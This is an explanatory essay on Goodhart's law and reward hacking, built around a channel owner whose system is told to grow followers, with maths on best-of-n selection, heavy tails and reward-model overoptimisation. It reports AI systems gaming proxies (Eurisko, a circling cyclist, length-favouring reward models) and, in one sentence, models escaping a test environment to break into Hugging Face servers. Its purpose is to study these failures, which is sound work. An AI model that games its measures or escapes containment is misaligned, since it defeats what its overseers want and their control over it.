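# Measurable proxies and unintended paths: what happens when a system is told to grow an audience

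## What does it mean to give a system a measurable goal?

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the remark in 1975 about the money supply, and social scientists noticed much the same thing in schools and offices at about that time. The corresponding problem in artificial intelligence, called *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*, is that a system scores well on the quantity its designers chose while failing at, or damaging, the thing they wanted. This can happen wherever someone tells a system to raise a number, commonly an audience figure such as followers, views or watch time.

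### An educational channel

Suppose the owner of an educational video channel tells a system to "grow the audience" and judges the result by follower count. The system might be a program that ranks videos, a language model that writes scripts and titles, or an agent, which is a language model that can use software to post, reply, spend money, read the statistics and post again.

The owner wants people who learn something and choose to return. That is her *true goal*, meaning what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. She mostly can't measure it, because a viewer who finally understood fractions may leave no trace of it, and one who comes back every day may do so out of habit. The follower count is free, exact and always up to date, so she uses it as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of the true goal. She could also have picked some form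 of *engagement*, the recorded reactions to content such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Her choice is reasonable. Among channels that simply publish lessons, the better teachers probably do gain more followers, so the count looked like a good sign at first.

A *path* is a way of raising the proxy. Better lessons, titles that promise more than the video delivers, invented stories about the teacher's life, and fake followers bought in bulk are all paths. Each adds to the count, but only better lessons plainly serve the goal. Misleading titles are arguable, since someone drawn in by one may stay and learn. An *unintended path* is one the designer did not foresee or would reject. The owner would immediately reject fake followers if asked. Other paths have never occurred to her, so she has given no instructions about them.

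Her instruction is also an *open-ended objective*, because it tells the system to raise a quantity without setting a target level, an end date or a list of permitted means. "Reach 12,000 followers by June by publishing two lessons a week" would set all three. Without a target level, another hundred followers are always worth having, however many the channel already has. Without an end date, the system has no natural point at which to stop and let someone review its work. Without a list of permitted means, anything that raises the count qualifies. Setting only one of these limits leaves the other gaps open. For example, a system given only a target of 12,000 followers could meet it by buying the accounts it still needs.

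Leaving the target level out of a goal can do harm by itself. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes an imaginary bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory makes real bottles, as instructed, but has no instruction that would make it stop.

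### Trained goals and prompted goals

A *policy* is the rule that determines how a system acts in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the policy assigns probabilities to what comes next, so the same request can produce different scripts. The owner can use training or a prompt to steer the policy toward her goal, and these methods fail in different ways.

Training changes the policy itself. A developer has the model write many scripts, scores each by the followers it gained (or by a second model's prediction of them), and adjusts the model's weights so that scripts like the high scorers become more probable. The developer doesn't have to tell the model what the score measures. Training strengthens whatever traits accompanied high scores, which might be clear explanation, flattery, or a confident tone about doubtful facts. The developer finds out which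 by examining the outputs afterwards. The model may also keep the habit on tasks that aren't scored by followers, and removing it usually takes more training.

Prompting a model does not change its weights. The owner writes "grow the audience" into the instructions, and the model responds as its earlier training disposes it to. Failure here looks more like a misunderstanding between a client and a contractor. The instruction omits conditions that the owner took for granted, and the model fills the gap based on its training, well or badly. The owner can rewrite the instruction in a minute if she notices the problem. But wording that worked with one model may work differently with its successor, because so much of the instruction's meaning depends on how the model was trained.

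Prompting and selection can happen together. An agent with only a prompted goal can post ten titles, see which gained the most followers, and write the next ten like those. This selects its behaviour for follower count, even though its weights never change. The word *optimiser* covers any process that searches for or selects whatever scores highest on a proxy, whether a training algorithm, an agent with access to its own statistics or a marketing department.

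### How hard the system pushes

A system's *base policy* is how it behaves before it is optimised for the proxy. In the channel example, the base policy produces the scripts a language model writes when someone asks for a lesson without mentioning followers. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process selects for behaviour that scores high on the proxy. Researchers often measure it by how far the system's behaviour has moved from the base policy.

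The easiest case to calculate is "best of *n*". The model drafts *n* scripts from its base policy, a scoring program predicts how many followers each would gain, and the owner publishes the top one. With *n* = 1, the published script is an ordinary sample from the base policy. As *n* grows, the published scripts look less and less like what the model ordinarily writes.

The usual yardstick for that drift is the *KL divergence* (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the base policy produces script *x* with probability Q(*x*), and the selection procedure publishes it with probability P(*x*), then

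KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(*x*) · ln( P(*x*) / Q(*x*) ).

The logarithm measures how much more or less often the new policy produces each script than the old one did, and the sum averages this over the scripts the new policy produces. The result is zero if the policy has not changed. It is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

For best of *n* the sum has a neat answer. Rank every script the base policy might write by its score, and let *u* be the fraction that score lower than a given script. That script wins if the other *n* − 1 drafts all rank below it, which has probability *u*ⁿ⁻¹, and any of the *n* drafts might be the winner. So selection multiplies the script's probability by *n·u*ⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners gives

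KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

For *n* = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. Alongside the formula, the table gives a more tangible quantity, the chance that the scoring program ranks the published script in the top one per cent of what the base policy would write.

| Drafts (*n*) | KL divergence (nats) | Chance that the winner is a top-1% script |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 4% |
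| 16 | 1.84 | 15% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 47% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 92% |

The formula assumes that no two drafts tie. If the model writes the same script every time, choosing among sixteen drafts changes nothing, so in general the formula gives an upper limit. More importantly, KL divergence measures the size of a shift but not its direction, so a shift towards clearer diagrams and a shift towards more alarming titles can both measure 1.84 nats.

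More pressure brings out rare behaviour. Say the base policy invents a personal story in one script out of a thousand, and the scoring program scores such stories highly. The chance of finding one is less than 2% among 16 drafts but about 63% among 1,000, and when one turns up, it gets selected. The owner who tested her system with a handful of drafts would have seen nothing wrong. Training can go further and make the rare behaviour common, because each round changes the policy that produces the next round's drafts.

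### Earlier forms of the warning

Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, was writing about machines that learned to play checkers well enough to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He supposed that someone would one day train a machine for war the same way, on war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country really wanted, Wiener expected a policy that would secure "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything else, including national survival. He therefore advised that the purpose put into a machine should be the one its users really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". His advice concerned machines that act too fast, or too irrevocably, for anyone to interfere once they have started, a condition later writers tend to omit. An owner who checks her channel every evening and can undo the day's work has much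 less to fear from a mediocre proxy than one who checks twice a year.

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more they will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. He gave the example of achievement tests. Under normal teaching, scores are a fair sign of what pupils know, but once they become the aim of the teaching, they lose that value and the teaching suffers too. Both can happen to the channel, so that the owner can no longer rely on the count as a measure and the lessons also get worse.

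Goodhart's own case, which was less about cheating, began in 1970, when he and his colleagues at the Bank of England found what looked like a stable relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for replacing its direct controls on lending with interest rates alone. Within a couple of years, the relation had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of this to the change of regime, which encouraged banks to compete so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it again. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart also noticed that in most developed countries in those years, the relation nearly always failed worst for the definition of money the central bank had chosen to watch.

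Goodhart put the observation in what he calls "a jocular footnote" to a paper for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. Goodhart (1984) describes running the new system as "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of that paper. In the sentence people usually quote from 1975, he wrote that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse" when pressure is put on it for control purposes. His 1997 memoir gives the wording as "will collapse", a stronger claim that is harder to defend.

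The management scholar Steven Kerr published his essay on reward systems in the same year, 1975, and updated it two decades later. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid policyholders complained, while overpaid ones mostly kept quiet, so new employees soon learned the office rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" One cause Kerr names is managers' fascination with an "objective" criterion, though he allows that simple numerical standards may work in highly predictable parts of an organisation. Another is hypocrisy. He suggests that the people giving the rewards were sometimes getting what they wanted all along, whatever they claimed. For example, a channel owner who lives off advertising might say she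 deplores clickbait but be quite content with it, in which case her stated goal is not her true one.

The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), in *Audit in the British University system*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was passing on a formulation that Keith Hoskin, a historian of accounting, had published the year before. It is the easiest of these formulations to apply elsewhere, but also the crudest, because it treats a measure as either good or not, whereas Goodhart's regularity fails under *pressure*, which can be light or heavy. An owner who chooses whichever of two drafts is predicted to gain more followers has, strictly speaking, made the count a target, but she has probably done her channel no harm.

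### The names in AI research

AI researchers encountered this phenomenon well before they agreed on a name for it. Around 1983 Eurisko, a program that evolved its own rules of thumb and rated their usefulness, gave its highest rating to a rule whose only effect was to get itself credited with other rules' successes. In 1998 researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a numerical reward) to teach a simulated cyclist to ride to a destination. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but forgot to penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

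*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, brought the term "reward hacking" into wider use and listed it among five practical problems for the field. The sources it identified include measures that break down under strong optimisation and interference with the reward signal itself. In the channel example, a system would interfere with the signal by editing the audience counter instead of growing the audience. "Specification gaming" became the preferred term at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, whose researchers compared it in 2020 to a student copying homework instead of learning the material. Strictly, "reward" suggests a number used in training, while "specification" more easily covers an instruction in a prompt, but many authors use both terms to mean scoring well on the proxy while failing or harming the true goal.

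The early examples were mostly toy problems, and a programmer could patch them once someone noticed. Later ones are more harmful. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their closed environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for information about the test.

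## Why does a good measure go wrong when it is pushed hard?

When the owner of the educational channel chose follower count as her proxy, ordinary lessons that taught well also tended to gain more followers. But an optimiser keeps only the lessons with unusually high counts, and a lesson can reach such a count for reasons that had little effect on average. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can break the relation between a proxy and its goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Regressional failure affects every imperfect measure and usually does the least damage. Any of the other three can leave the owner worse off than if she had optimised nothing.

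### Four ways for the count to mislead

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. A lesson's follower count reflects the quality of the teaching and a good deal of luck, such as whether the lesson came out the week before an exam. The lessons with the highest counts tend to be both good and lucky, and so less good than their counts suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

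In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation moves the system into a region where the old relation no longer holds. Sometimes the relation was always more complicated than it looked. For example, the owner may have used only mild titles, and the livelier ones brought both more followers and more attentive viewers. A system that keeps making titles livelier soon goes beyond that range and attracts crowds who have no interest in fractions. In other cases the relation changes past some point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. The channel might pass a similar point when the platform starts recommending it to strangers, who follow it for the jokes. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional and extremal failure to interpolation and extrapolation, and considers extremal failure harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply.

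*Causal* Goodhart requires someone to intervene. In the past, viewers who learned something followed the channel to get the next lesson, so following was a sign of learning. If the system now reserves the answer sheets for followers, more people follow without learning more. The most direct intervention is to buy followers in bulk, which changes the measure itself, as a teacher does by altering grades. This can happen even if the owner understood everything correctly beforehand. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a perfectly accurate model of wind speeds stops being accurate once someone uses it to build enough windmills to slow the wind.

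*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Someone who sells fake accounts may make them follow well-known teachers so that the accounts look real, which inflates the follower count even though nobody at the channel asked for it. The owner may also create the problem herself by paying an agency for each new follower. Manheim and Garrabrant classify such arrangements as the "cobra effect", after the (possibly untrue) story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them.

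These mechanisms often occur together, but which ones are possible depends on what the system can do. A program that only ranks finished scripts applies selection, which is enough to cause regressional and extremal failure. An agent that can buy advertising, change the sign-up page and reply to viewers can also cause causal failure, because it can intervene.

### Luck alone disappoints but does not harm

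The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let G be a post's true worth, measured in standard deviations from the channel's average, and let X be luck of the same typical size. Suppose that both follow the standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), that neither depends on the other, and that the proxy is their sum, M = G + X. Then

E[G | M = m] = m/2.

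On average, a post is worth half its score. Worth and luck have identical distributions and add up to the score, m, so by symmetry each must average half of m. An even split is also the most likely way to reach a high score. For a score of 4.6, a post with 2.3 of worth and 2.3 of luck is about 200 times as likely as a post of average worth with 4.6 of luck.

Now suppose the owner publishes the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, and the proxy varies √2 times as widely as a standard normal, so the winner scores about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3. She would be disappointed if she took the score at face value, but the post is still better than about 99% of what the channel ordinarily produces, and even a perfect measure would only have got her to 3.24. Searching through more drafts helps, but slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026),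 a paper on best-of-*n* selection, uses the classical upper bound √(2 ln *n*) for the average maximum of *n* standard normal draws. The bound is 3.7 for 1,000 drafts and only 5.3 for a million.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general version for independent normal errors. The expected goal G rises linearly with the proxy, with slope Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)), where X is the error. If luck has three times the variance of quality, each extra point of score adds only a quarter of a point of expected quality, but a higher score still means a better post on average. Regressional failure of this kind therefore cannot by itself make the goal decline.

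*Embedded Agency* mentions the obvious correction, "just use Bayes", which here means discounting each score for the luck it probably contains. Halving every score lowers the owner's expectations enough that she is no longer disappointed, but the same post still ranks first, so she still publishes it. Discounting changes her choice only if some posts have noisier scores than others.

### When a few errors are enormous

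The comforting result depends on how luck is distributed. Normally distributed luck has a light tail, meaning that very large values are extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed when the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. A channel's luck might well be heavy-tailed if a single mention by a celebrity can bring in more followers than a year of lessons.

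In the next case, the goal is still normal and independent of luck, but luck follows a power law, with P(X > *x*) = 1/*x*³ for every *x* above 1. Luck now averages 1.5 instead of zero, but this doesn't affect the ranking because it adds the same constant to every score. Its variance is 0.75, which is lower than that of the normal luck. Across all posts, the new proxy therefore correlates better with the goal, at 0.76 compared with 0.71 before. The table gives the average worth of the posts that survive selection.

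| Posts kept, by proxy score | Average goal, normal luck | Average goal, power-law luck |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Top 0.01% | 2.8 | 0.1 |

If an owner used each proxy to pick the top tenth of her posts, she would slightly prefer the one with power-law luck. If she picked only the top post in a thousand, that proxy would be almost useless, because a very high score is likely to come mostly from luck. A score of 10 is nearly 17,000 times as likely to come from an average post with 10 points of luck as from a post with 5 points of worth and 5 of luck.

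Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both columns. They assume that the error is independent of the goal and that posts are selected for scoring above an ever higher threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense) and the goal's own tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected goal falls back to the average of unselected posts. The "catastrophe" of the title is that the optimisation then achieves nothing. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal rises without limit.

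They prove a related result about training that does not assume independence. When the base policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time but very occasionally produces something with an enormous score, so limiting KL divergence may not stop a policy from exploiting the proxy.

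*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a *weak* Goodhart effect, where further optimisation doesn't help the goal, from a *strong* one, where it harms the goal. Most of the paper's cases assume that the proxy's error is independent of the goal. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed, the expected goal rises to a plateau as selection gets stricter and then stays there, which is the weak effect. With power-law error, it rises and then falls back to 0.5, the average with no selection. During the fall, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top candidates. This happens because a poor post needs a larger error than a good one to pass a high threshold, and under a power law, the larger the required error, the further the actual error tends to exceed it. The very highest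 scores therefore belong disproportionately to the poorer posts.

For this bounded case they suggest a rule of thumb that the fraction of candidates kept should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. At a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping about half of them. At 0.99 it means 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995, which few measures of anything human come near. But the rule applies to a particular combination of tails, and other combinations allow much harder selection. When the goal and the error both follow power laws and the goal has the thicker tail, the proxy becomes *more* reliable the harder one selects. This could be the owner's situation if a handful of her lessons are vastly better than the rest and luck varies less. In another of their examples, the error has the thicker tail but is very small overall,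 and the harmful effect appears only when one selects about one candidate in four million.

### When the worst posts get the largest errors

If the error in a post's measured score is independent of the post's quality, a better post is always at least as likely to pass a threshold as a worse one, so the selected posts cannot be worse on average than unselected ones. The strong effect in the bounded example therefore leaves the owner worse off than if she had stopped earlier, but never worse off than if she had not started. Optimisation can leave her worse off than when she began only if the posts that fail her goal tend to have larger errors.

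A small share of bad drafts can be enough to make a good measure fail. Suppose that 99 drafts in 100 are honest, and that for these the score equals the worth and follows a standard normal distribution. The remaining draft contains an invented family tragedy, which is worth −3 but scores 5. The correlation between score and worth over all drafts is about 0.73, much as in the examples above. If the owner publishes the highest-scoring of 10 drafts, its expected worth is about 1.1, well above that of a draft picked at random. Somewhere between 50 and 60 drafts, this advantage disappears. At 100 drafts the expected worth is about −1, and at 1,000 the owner almost always publishes an invented tragedy. The damage comes entirely from the link between high error and low worth. Heavy tails play no part, since no draft's score exceeds its worth by more than 8.

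El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct the worst case, in which the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so the proxy would pass most routine checks. Only the thickness of the error's tail varies with the goal, and it is thickest for the worst outcomes. As selection on the proxy gets stricter, the expected value of the goal goes to minus infinity.

A dependence between goal and error can also be harmless. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study a goal and an error that are normally distributed and correlated. As long as the goal varies more than the error, pushing the proxy keeps raising the goal without limit, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers fades to zero. They call this effect "benign". So if the owner looks only at her twenty most successful posts and finds that the count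 barely predicts which of them taught best, she cannot conclude that selecting by the count has stopped working.

In their other example, a heavy-tailed error is typically largest when the goal is small, and the goal then sinks to its minimum. Oddly, it sinks faster when the error's tail is *lighter*. So the tail does not settle the matter by itself once goal and error depend on each other. (They reserve "strong" for this kind of fall to the minimum, a stricter use than in the 2024 paper.)

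A proxy can still fail when its error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, if the error is not independent of quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, posts within one standard deviation of average quality have very noisy scores, and all other posts have exact scores. Nearly all extreme scores then come from the middling posts. As selection gets stronger, the expected quality of the selected posts levels off at the upper edge of the middle band (1, although their footnote gives the limit as 0), and further selection does not reach the excellent posts above it.

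A feedback loop can produce this sort of dependence without anyone intending it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender whose items are numbers and whose user's taste drifts towards whatever the user has already seen. They choose among recommenders using a measure of user satisfaction. Its only error is to assume that the user resists this drift ten times as strongly as they really do. Across 100,000 candidate recommenders, the measure and the true satisfaction score correlate at 0.8. The recommender that scores highest on the measure, at 61,099, has a true score of 986, whereas the best available true score is 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive but not compelling. Still, a channel has the same structure if it shapes its viewers' tastes while measuring its success by their reactions.

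### The curves OpenAI measured

These results are about assumed distributions, so they still had to be tested on real models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chat assistants usable, was the natural place to do this. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a *reward model* to predict those choices, and then optimise a language model for the reward model's score. The reward model serves as the proxy because measuring the goal at every stage would mean paying people to judge a huge number of answers.

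Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, avoided the expense of human judges by replacing them with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model, which cost almost nothing. The gold model never changed, so a fall in the gold score meant that the language model's answers had become worse by the experiment's own standard.

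The gold score rose and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and set the base policy's gold score to zero. For best of *n*, the gold score followed

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The constant α sets how fast the score climbs at first, and β how strongly the decline builds up with distance. The slope of the curve is α − 2β*d*, so the peak lies at *d* = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β. At twice that distance the gain has vanished, and beyond it the optimised answers are worse than the original ones.

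With made-up constants of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at *d* = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 drafts per question. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or roughly 200 billion drafts per question. Few people could generate that many, so best of *n* is unlikely to push a proxy like this one far enough to erase the gain.

For reinforcement learning, which can push further, Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve, R(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*), which peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). They warn that the formula probably fails near zero, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best of *n*, both to reach its peak and to fall from it, so a given number of nats does not mean the same amount of pressure in both methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

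The formula for best of *n* was chosen using data up to 1,000 drafts, and it accurately predicted results up to 60,000 drafts, about 10 nats. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores and milder declines, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The size of the language model being optimised had surprisingly little effect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

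In terms of the four mechanisms, Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in α to regressional failure and most of the decline (the β term) to extremal failure. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial failure from models as weak as the ones they tested, and advised against extrapolating the curves to stronger ones. The gold model is also only a proxy for what people want, and the setup leaves out that source of error, so real overoptimisation could be worse than these curves show.

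The decline was a puzzle for the theory of tails, which predicts no decline when errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models by scoring 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores on the chat model's texts looked roughly normal, and those on the random strings were at least compatible with a light tail. They also searched for unusual inputs with enormous rewards, but found only inputs with modest rewards, which the chat model would almost never have written. They favor the explanation that the errors are not independent, because whatever earns an undeserved score from a reward model also tends to be something people dislike. They allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

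### What later work has changed

Rise and fall was the standard picture after 2022. Newer work keeps it as one possibility among several. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treats best of *n* and related ways of selecting outputs without retraining the model. Under fairly common conditions, it proves that the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. That leaves four shapes: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. The theorem bears the title "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which is odd, since steady improvement is on its own list. What it does establish is useful enough. If the curve can turn only once, an owner who sees clear evidence of decline has no second peak to hope for. (A single turn is not universal, though. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical work on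 one further type of error suggested a rise, a fall and another rise, which they report with some caution.)

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains when the decline occurs for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose that the scores of right answers are normal with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of wrong answers are normal with μ₂ and σ₂. If right answers score higher on average (μ₁ > μ₂) but wrong ones vary more (σ₂ > σ₁), best of *n* first improves accuracy and eventually reduces it. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

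*n*\* = exp( (μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2(σ₂ − σ₁)² ).

With means one point apart, the turning point is about 3,000 drafts if the standard deviations differ by 0.25, and about 7 if they differ by 0.5. The formula only approximates the best *n*, but it shows how sensitive the turning point is to a quantity that developers rarely measure. Like the example of the invented tragedies, but more realistically, it also shows that a minority of bad posts with erratic scores can spoil a proxy that is right on average, even without a heavy tail.

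*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reruns OpenAI's experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 drafts. It reports that a single "square-root-logarithmic" form fits well across proxy sizes, noise levels and optimisation methods, whereas Gao and colleagues needed one formula for best of *n* and another for reinforcement learning. The exact equations of 2022 are therefore best read as good descriptions of one set of models. The more lasting contribution of the 2022 work is its method, which provides a cheap, artificial standard against which anyone can measure a proxy.

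Systems whose weights never change can also fail this way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a case in which someone refined a prompt by trial and selection. One rewording raised a score for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0% because the system had begun to imitate the expected vocabulary. Its precision in finding defects, the actual task, did not improve, and an owner who watched only the score would have missed this. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's terms, this looks like a weak effect, meaning wasted effort without visible harm.

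### When a proxy holds up

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe reward hacking as "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks", because a single score has to stand for many human concerns. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the strong Goodhart effect is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. They reason that the gap between proxy and intention is unlikely to satisfy the narrow conditions for a good outcome, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

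The mathematics shows that pushing a proxy hard goes wrong under certain conditions, not that it always does. Maier and colleagues argue about how often those conditions fail, which no theorem settles. Their point about the breaking point is stronger. Gao and colleagues could predict their peaks only because they had the gold score to fit curves to. An owner with no access to the true goal sees the proxy keep rising both before and after the peak.

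A positive correlation, however, guarantees very little. The examples above had correlations between 0.71 and 0.8, and their outcomes ranged from unlimited improvement to near-certain disaster. Correlation describes all posts, most of which are ordinary, while an optimiser selects the few with the highest scores. The outcome therefore depends on whether the proxy still ranks better posts above worse ones among those few. It can do so even when its values are far off, as with a follower counter that adds 500 to every total. A proxy that is almost exactly right about nearly every post can still fail if it misranks the ones at the top.

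So the follower count should remain a good measure under heavy selection if its errors have lighter tails than the differences in quality between posts, and if bad posts don't get larger or more erratic errors than good ones. The optimiser also has to stay among the kinds of post for which someone has compared followers with learning. This is easy to arrange if a person wrote all the candidates and would be content to publish any of them. It is much harder with a model that invents new kinds of post, particularly if the count leaves out something the owner cares about, such as honesty. There must also be no easy way to raise the count by means other than the lessons, and nobody whose pay depends on finding one.

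If the owner can't establish all this, she can still use the count, provided she optimises it less hard and sometimes measures the goal itself. She could give a short quiz to a random sample of viewers, compare the lessons chosen from 4, 16 and 64 drafts, and stop increasing the number of drafts when the quiz results stop improving. She could also use the new results to retrain whatever program predicts her followers. Gao and colleagues estimate that in reinforcement learning, splitting a run of total distance *d* into *k* equal stages, with a new proxy for each, adds β*d* ln *k* to the final gold score. This estimate assumes that the constants stay the same from stage to stage, and the new proxies recover none of the regressional loss. The quiz is also a proxy, but it can remain fairly accurate as long as nobody optimises for it.

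## Why does an outcome measure leave so many paths open?

A follower count ranks results without recording how a channel achieved them. A thousand followers attracted by clear lessons add the same amount to the total as a thousand bought from a dealer in fake accounts. All policies that reach the same count therefore score equally, even if the channel's owner would be delighted with one and appalled by another. Since the score doesn't reflect her intentions, the choice among these policies depends on something else, usually which one is easiest.

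Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to reducing many human concerns to one score. When a valid proof and a fabricated argument score alike, as in their example, training tends to favour whichever is easier to produce.

Several methods may meet a fixed target equally well, but an open-ended objective favours the one that produces the most. Suppose the owner gives an agent £1,000 to spend, and a new follower costs £5 through better lessons, £1 through misleading titles and 2p through a dealer who sells accounts. If she asks for 200 followers, all three methods succeed. If she asks for as many as possible, they yield 200, 1,000 and 50,000 followers, so only buying accounts from the dealer meets the objective.

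When a language model writes drafts and a program picks the top scorer, the easiest path is whatever the model already writes most often, which is not always what takes the fewest resources. If nine in ten of the drafts tied for the top score are honest, a random choice among them will be honest nine times in ten. The model's earlier training can therefore protect the owner as long as honest drafts score as high as dishonest ones.

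Outcome measures are attractive partly because they don't specify the method. If the owner dictated every step, she would get only the methods she already knew, whereas a system that chooses its own might find a better way to explain fractions.

### Resources move to whatever the measure counts

Trouble can arise even without fake accounts, because time and money are limited. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes that a person values. More of any attribute makes the person better off but uses up shared resources, and each attribute has a minimum. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. The robot then keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as the resources allow.

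Suppose the channel has 16 hours a week to divide between titles, new videos, fact-checking and answering viewers' questions. The true value is the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each, so every extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. Followers respond only to titles and new videos, so the proxy is the sum of just those two square roots. At the start, the channel uses only 8 of its 16 hours.

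| Hours (titles, videos, checking, questions) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 6, 6, 2, 2 | 4.90 | 7.73 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 5.29 | 7.29 |
| 8, 8, 0, 0 | 5.66 | 5.66 |

While there are idle hours to fill, both numbers rise. After that, any extra time for titles and videos must come from checking and questions, so the true value falls while the proxy keeps rising. By the end, the proxy has doubled and the true value has returned to its starting level, although the channel works twice as many hours. Most of the loss comes late. Taking the first two hours from checking and questions lowers the true value by 0.44, and taking the last two lowers it by 1.63, yet both changes add nearly the same amount to the proxy. Spending four of the 16 hours on each task would have produced the highest true value, 8.

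Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, with or without the square roots, every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its minimum if the robot's changes settle down at all. This is because as long as fact-checking has any time left, the robot can score higher by moving a little of it to titles, so it has not finished. They also note that this outcome need not be bad, since the minimum may be tolerable.

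How bad the outcome gets depends on how much people lose as an attribute runs out. Suppose the value of each task is the natural logarithm of its hours, which suits things a lesson can't do without, such as accuracy. The true value then rises from 2.77 to 4.97 as the idle hours are filled. It drops to −5.05 when checking and questions are down to a hundredth of an hour each, and keeps falling without limit as their time approaches zero.

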